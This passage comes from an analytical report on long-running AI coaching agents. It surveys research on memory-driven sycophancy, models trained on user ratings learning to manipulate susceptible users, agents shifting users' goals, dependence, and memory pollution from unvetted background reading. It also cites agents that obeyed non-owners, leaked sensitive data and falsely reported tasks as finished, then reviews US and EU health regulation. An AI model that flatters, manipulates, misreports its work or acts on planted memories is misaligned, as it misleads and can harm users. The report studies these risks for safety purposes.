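For the running coach, the safest design is probably to limit what the model sees. When the model writes to the club, the harness could supply only the runner's name and availability. The model would then be unable to mention the antidepressant, however poor its judgment, but someone would have to decide which facts each kind of recipient may receive. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), researchers have put more work into demonstrating leaks than into enforcing such limits.

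### Memory and flattery

Sycophancy is usually a response to something in the current message. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that when an agent has memory, a user's belief can influence its answer without the user repeating it. A runner who once told a coaching agent "I'm tough, I train through pain" may get a more permissive answer about a sore calf three months later.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on an online forum, where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

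Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile summarising them. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
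| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations in three of the models. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised sycophancy in three models, by 5 to 15 points. Some of the effect may therefore come from more text in the context window, whatever its content.

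On political questions, the model's answers moved closer to a student's views only when the model had correctly inferred those views. The shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Jain and colleagues compared answers with and without context, so they didn't measure whether sycophancy keeps growing from month to month. They also built the profiles themselves, and commercial memory features may work differently. GPT 5.1's results show that memory doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

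*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later found the problem in newer models too. It gave 18 models short lists of memories and factual questions to which the user's beliefs were irrelevant. The beliefs distorted the median model's answers in 97% of cases. As in the workspace study, the researchers had searched for cases that provoke failure, so 97% is not a good estimate of the rate in ordinary conversations. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories. Switching memory off would prevent the distortion, but the coach would also lose useful memories, such as the one about the calf.

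A better remedy is to label each stored note by its role. "The physiotherapist advised against hills" is evidence, "prefers mornings" is a preference, and "I can train through pain" is a belief that should carry no weight in a medical question. Jain and colleagues also suggest comparing an answer with one produced without the user's context. The coach could do this whenever the runner asks about pain. If the two answers disagree about whether to run, a person or a fixed rule could decide.

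### When the agent changes what the user wants

Over six months, a coach can influence what the runner finds satisfying, so a company might not avoid these problems by training its coach to satisfy the runner.

Imagine two coaches whose runners both want to finish a marathon in under four hours. One coach keeps to the goal, and its runner misses it by ten minutes. The other gradually persuades its runner that a relaxed 10-kilometre race is just as good. These invented ratings out of ten show how the verdict depends on when the runner gives it:

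| Runner's standard | Coach that kept the goal | Coach that lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes in week 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Wishes in week 26 | 6 | 9 |

A company that trains an AI running coach on users' current ratings would reward it for lowering a runner's goal. Judging the coach by the runner's original wishes would prevent this, but it would also penalise a coach that recommended a shorter race for a good reason, such as a serious injury.

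*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Standard methods assume a fixed reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. The paper instead writes the reward as *R*_θ(*s*, *a*), where θ represents the person's current preferences, and allows the agent's actions to change θ. An agent that maximises total reward can then succeed by serving the person's preferences or by shifting them towards something easier to serve.

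In a comparison of eight definitions of what it would mean for an agent to serve someone whose preferences change, each definition either permitted influence that the person might not want or made the agent too cautious. Having the agent plan over a shorter period can reduce its incentive to change people, but an agent that coaches someone needs to plan months ahead.

In 2024, Williams and colleagues showed that training on user ratings can teach models to manipulate and deceive. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy conversations and travel booking. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behave well with everyone else, so an average over all users would have hidden the problem. Extra safety training helped in some settings but made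 the manipulation subtler in others.

Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than people, and the models are now old, but the incentive doesn't depend on the model. A more capable coach would presumably be better at identifying which runners will accept a lower goal.

The coach could keep a dated record of the runner's goals, with the reason for each change and who proposed it. Every two months it could show the runner the original goal and ask whether the change still seems right. The company should check whether goals fall more often with its coach than with a human one, and avoid training the AI coach solely to get high ratings.

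### Dependence

Users can also come to rely too much on an agent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. They randomly assigned people to a text version or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

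The voice versions at first seemed to lead to less loneliness and dependence than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they used. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether using one at all did harm.

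In 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran trials with 3,532 participants in which they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them, and a month of use brought no clear benefit to their mental or social health.

Both studies lasted only about a month, and there seem to be no randomised trials that follow dependence for half a year or more. The studies were also about conversation, whereas a runner may depend on the coach without feeling attached to it. After six months of following daily instructions, some runners may no longer trust their own judgment about when to rest. A company could test for this by replacing the coach with a simple default schedule for a random group of users for two weeks and watching how they adjust their own training. If they do worse than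 they did before they had the coach, the coach has probably weakened their ability to manage their training. A coach that explains its decisions and lets the runner plan some weeks would make that less likely.

### False notes that act later

Saved information can also be false from the start. An agent that reads email and websites while its user is away may save a claim that nobody has checked. A false claim may be an honest mistake or a deliberate attempt to mislead the agent. Weeks later, the agent reads the claim as part of its own memory, with no sign that it could be false.

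*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) identifies three features of OpenClaw that together let outside material enter long-term memory without the user seeing it. The agent runs in the background, its background work shares a session with the user's conversations, and it routinely saves what it has read. Each feature is useful for a personal assistant.

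*Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a range of failures in agents with memory, email, files and contact with several people. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents in a live laboratory setting, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as adversaries. The 11 case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Several agents also reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. If an agent saves such a report, its next session starts with false information.

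The researchers were looking for failures and reported selected cases, so their study can't show how common such failures are. The two-week study was also too short to show how long a false note persists.

A false note can do a lot of damage in a long-running job. If the coach saves a wrong limit on weekly distance in week 3 and the runner notices in week 15, the note may have influenced 84 daily decisions. Correcting the note doesn't correct the schedules and summaries the coach derived from it. The harness should record where each note came from and which later notes depend on it, so someone can remove the whole chain. It could also store outside claims separately and ask the runner to confirm one before the coach uses it to change the training plan. As with approvals, the harness should reserve these confirmation requests for notes that affect safety, money or private information.

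### Where wellness ends and medicine begins

The rules that apply to a health agent depend largely on what its maker intends it to do. Since 2016, US law has excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its current interpretation in *General Wellness* (2026), which it revised on January 6. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows companies which products the agency intends to leave alone.

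A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk. Fitness, sleep, stress and weight management count as wellness. A maker may mention a chronic disease only to claim that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only if the link between those habits and the disease is generally accepted. A claim to treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy.

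The policy also covers wearable sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure without piercing the skin. The maker must intend the values only for wellness, and must validate any that resemble clinical measurements. The product may suggest that a health professional's opinion could help, but it may not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment. Applied to the running coach, these conditions would probably sort its messages as follows:

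| Message | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "You slept badly this week, so today's run is shorter." | Wellness |
| "This reading is outside your usual range. A health professional may be able to help." | Wellness, unless it is part of monitoring a disease |
| "Your heart rhythm suggests atrial fibrillation." | Medical device |
| "These exercises will treat your calf strain." | Probably a medical device |

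The coach could therefore stop qualifying as a general wellness product in week 10 without any change to its software. The FDA considers what a product does as well as how its maker advertises it, but the guidance doesn't discuss software that composes new advice for each user. The law firm Covington expects the revision to help innovation but also finds new ambiguities in it (*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products*, 2026).

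The FDA's test for low risk mainly concerns physical hazards, such as implants, needles, lasers and radiation. The agency accepts that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but treats it as low risk if it makes no claims about disease. The test doesn't cover whether an assistant flatters its user or discloses private facts. One of the FDA's examples of software that isn't a device can alert a family member to a user's unhealthy eating. Whether the family member should know is a question of contextual integrity, which device law doesn't cover.

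### Approval for software that keeps changing

If the coach is a medical device, its maker will usually need the FDA's authorisation before selling it, and a significant change can require a new application. In 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

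This works well for a program that detects irregular heartbeats, whose maker can promise to retrain it on more data and release the new version only if its accuracy stays above a stated level. It is much harder for an agent built on another company's general model. The coach's maker can't describe the next model before the other company has built it, and may not be able to keep the old one running.

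A plan controls changes to the product, but the coach may behave differently in week 20 than in week 1 just because its notes have changed. A sensible plan would require tests with long, partly outdated histories and limits on what the notes can alter. For example, the maker could let notes change the time of a run but never the rule that chest pain stops training.

### Health data outside the clinic

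The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle data on their behalf. Many Americans assume that it protects all their medical information, but it usually doesn't cover an app that a consumer chooses independently. HIPAA protects the physiotherapist's notes at the clinic, but generally not the copy that the runner sends to the coach. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, advises makers of health software to check HIPAA's requirements if they handle information that the law protects.

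The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers part of this gap. It can act against companies that mislead consumers about privacy or make health claims without adequate scientific evidence. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to notify users when someone obtains their data without authorisation. The rule also applies when the company itself shares the data without authorisation, as the FTC alleged in its 2023 case against GoodRx, a medicine discount service. If the coach mentioned the antidepressant in an email to the running club, that might count as a breach. But the runner had allowed the coach to send email, and it is unclear how far that permission extends.

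Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than a requested service needs. It also lets people have their health data deleted and sue over violations. The act covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as a counselling appointment that an agent works out from a date and a code.

### European rules

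The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to both wellness products and medical devices. A company generally needs explicit consent to process health data, and the EU's highest court has held that information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly can need the same protection. Before starting processing that is likely to be risky, the company must assess its effects on people. Users can demand that the company delete their data. Assistants in Jarin and colleagues' audit revealed details after deletion. If the companies had kept those details, that would be a serious problem under this rule.

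EU medical device law also excludes software intended only for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs clinical evidence and an assessment by an independent body. The maker must then monitor the product in use and report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require risk management, logs, human oversight and monitoring after release for medical devices that need such an independent assessment. As in the United States, a maker can have certain future changes assessed in advance. The Act also bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban would probably not cover an AI coach that slowly lowered a runner's ambitions, because the harm is small and hard to prove.

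The evidence that these rules demand differs greatly:

| Rules | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| FDA wellness policy | No review, but validation of clinical-looking values | No device reporting |
| FDA device rules | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence to an existing device | Reports of serious harm, and tests of planned changes |
| FTC rules | Scientific support for health claims | Notice of unauthorised disclosures |
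| Washington's health-data law | Consent for data beyond what the service needs | Access and deletion on request |
| EU data protection | A legal basis, and a risk assessment for risky processing | Deletion on request, and notice of breaches |
| EU device law | Clinical evidence, usually with independent assessment | Monitoring and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management and technical documentation | Logs, monitoring and incident reports |

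None of these rules specifically requires a company to test whether an agent still remembers an injury after six months or has become more sycophantic. A regulator could ask for such a test under the broader duties for medical devices, but the maker of a wellness coach may never be asked for one.

### Lighter or stricter rules

According to Chen's trade guide *FDA General Wellness Policy for Wearables* (2026), FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as the agency getting out of the way. There is a good argument for this. Most of what a fitness coach does resembles advice from a book or a friend, which needs no approval. A review that took a year would leave users with an outdated model, and its cost would favour the largest companies. Strict rules can also make a product less useful. To keep its wellness status, an assistant that recognises signs of a dangerous condition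 may have to recommend seeing a professional without naming the condition or saying how urgent it is.

Supporters of stricter rules can use the same example. If a product can recognise a dangerous condition, people will rely on it for that, regardless of its label. ChatGPT Health, in which doctors found triage errors, answers medical questions for the general public. Unlike a book, an agent knows the user's history, sends advice unprompted and may change the plan every day. FDA policy doesn't require proof that a wellness product works, and the FDA states that qualifying for the policy is no evidence that a product is safe or effective.

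Approval before release would miss many of the problems anyway. Suppose a coach gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 10,000 each month. A six-month trial with 400 people would have only a 21% chance of including a case. Among 500,000 users, there would be about 50 cases a month, but no one would notice the pattern unless someone collected the reports.

Stricter duties are therefore easiest to justify after release. A regulator could keep the easy route to market for wellness agents but require developers to keep logs, tell users when the model changes and report serious harm. It could also have independent testers check whether data deletion works. These duties would cost far less than a clinical trial for every update, but they would still burden small companies, and the logs would be more sensitive data to protect.
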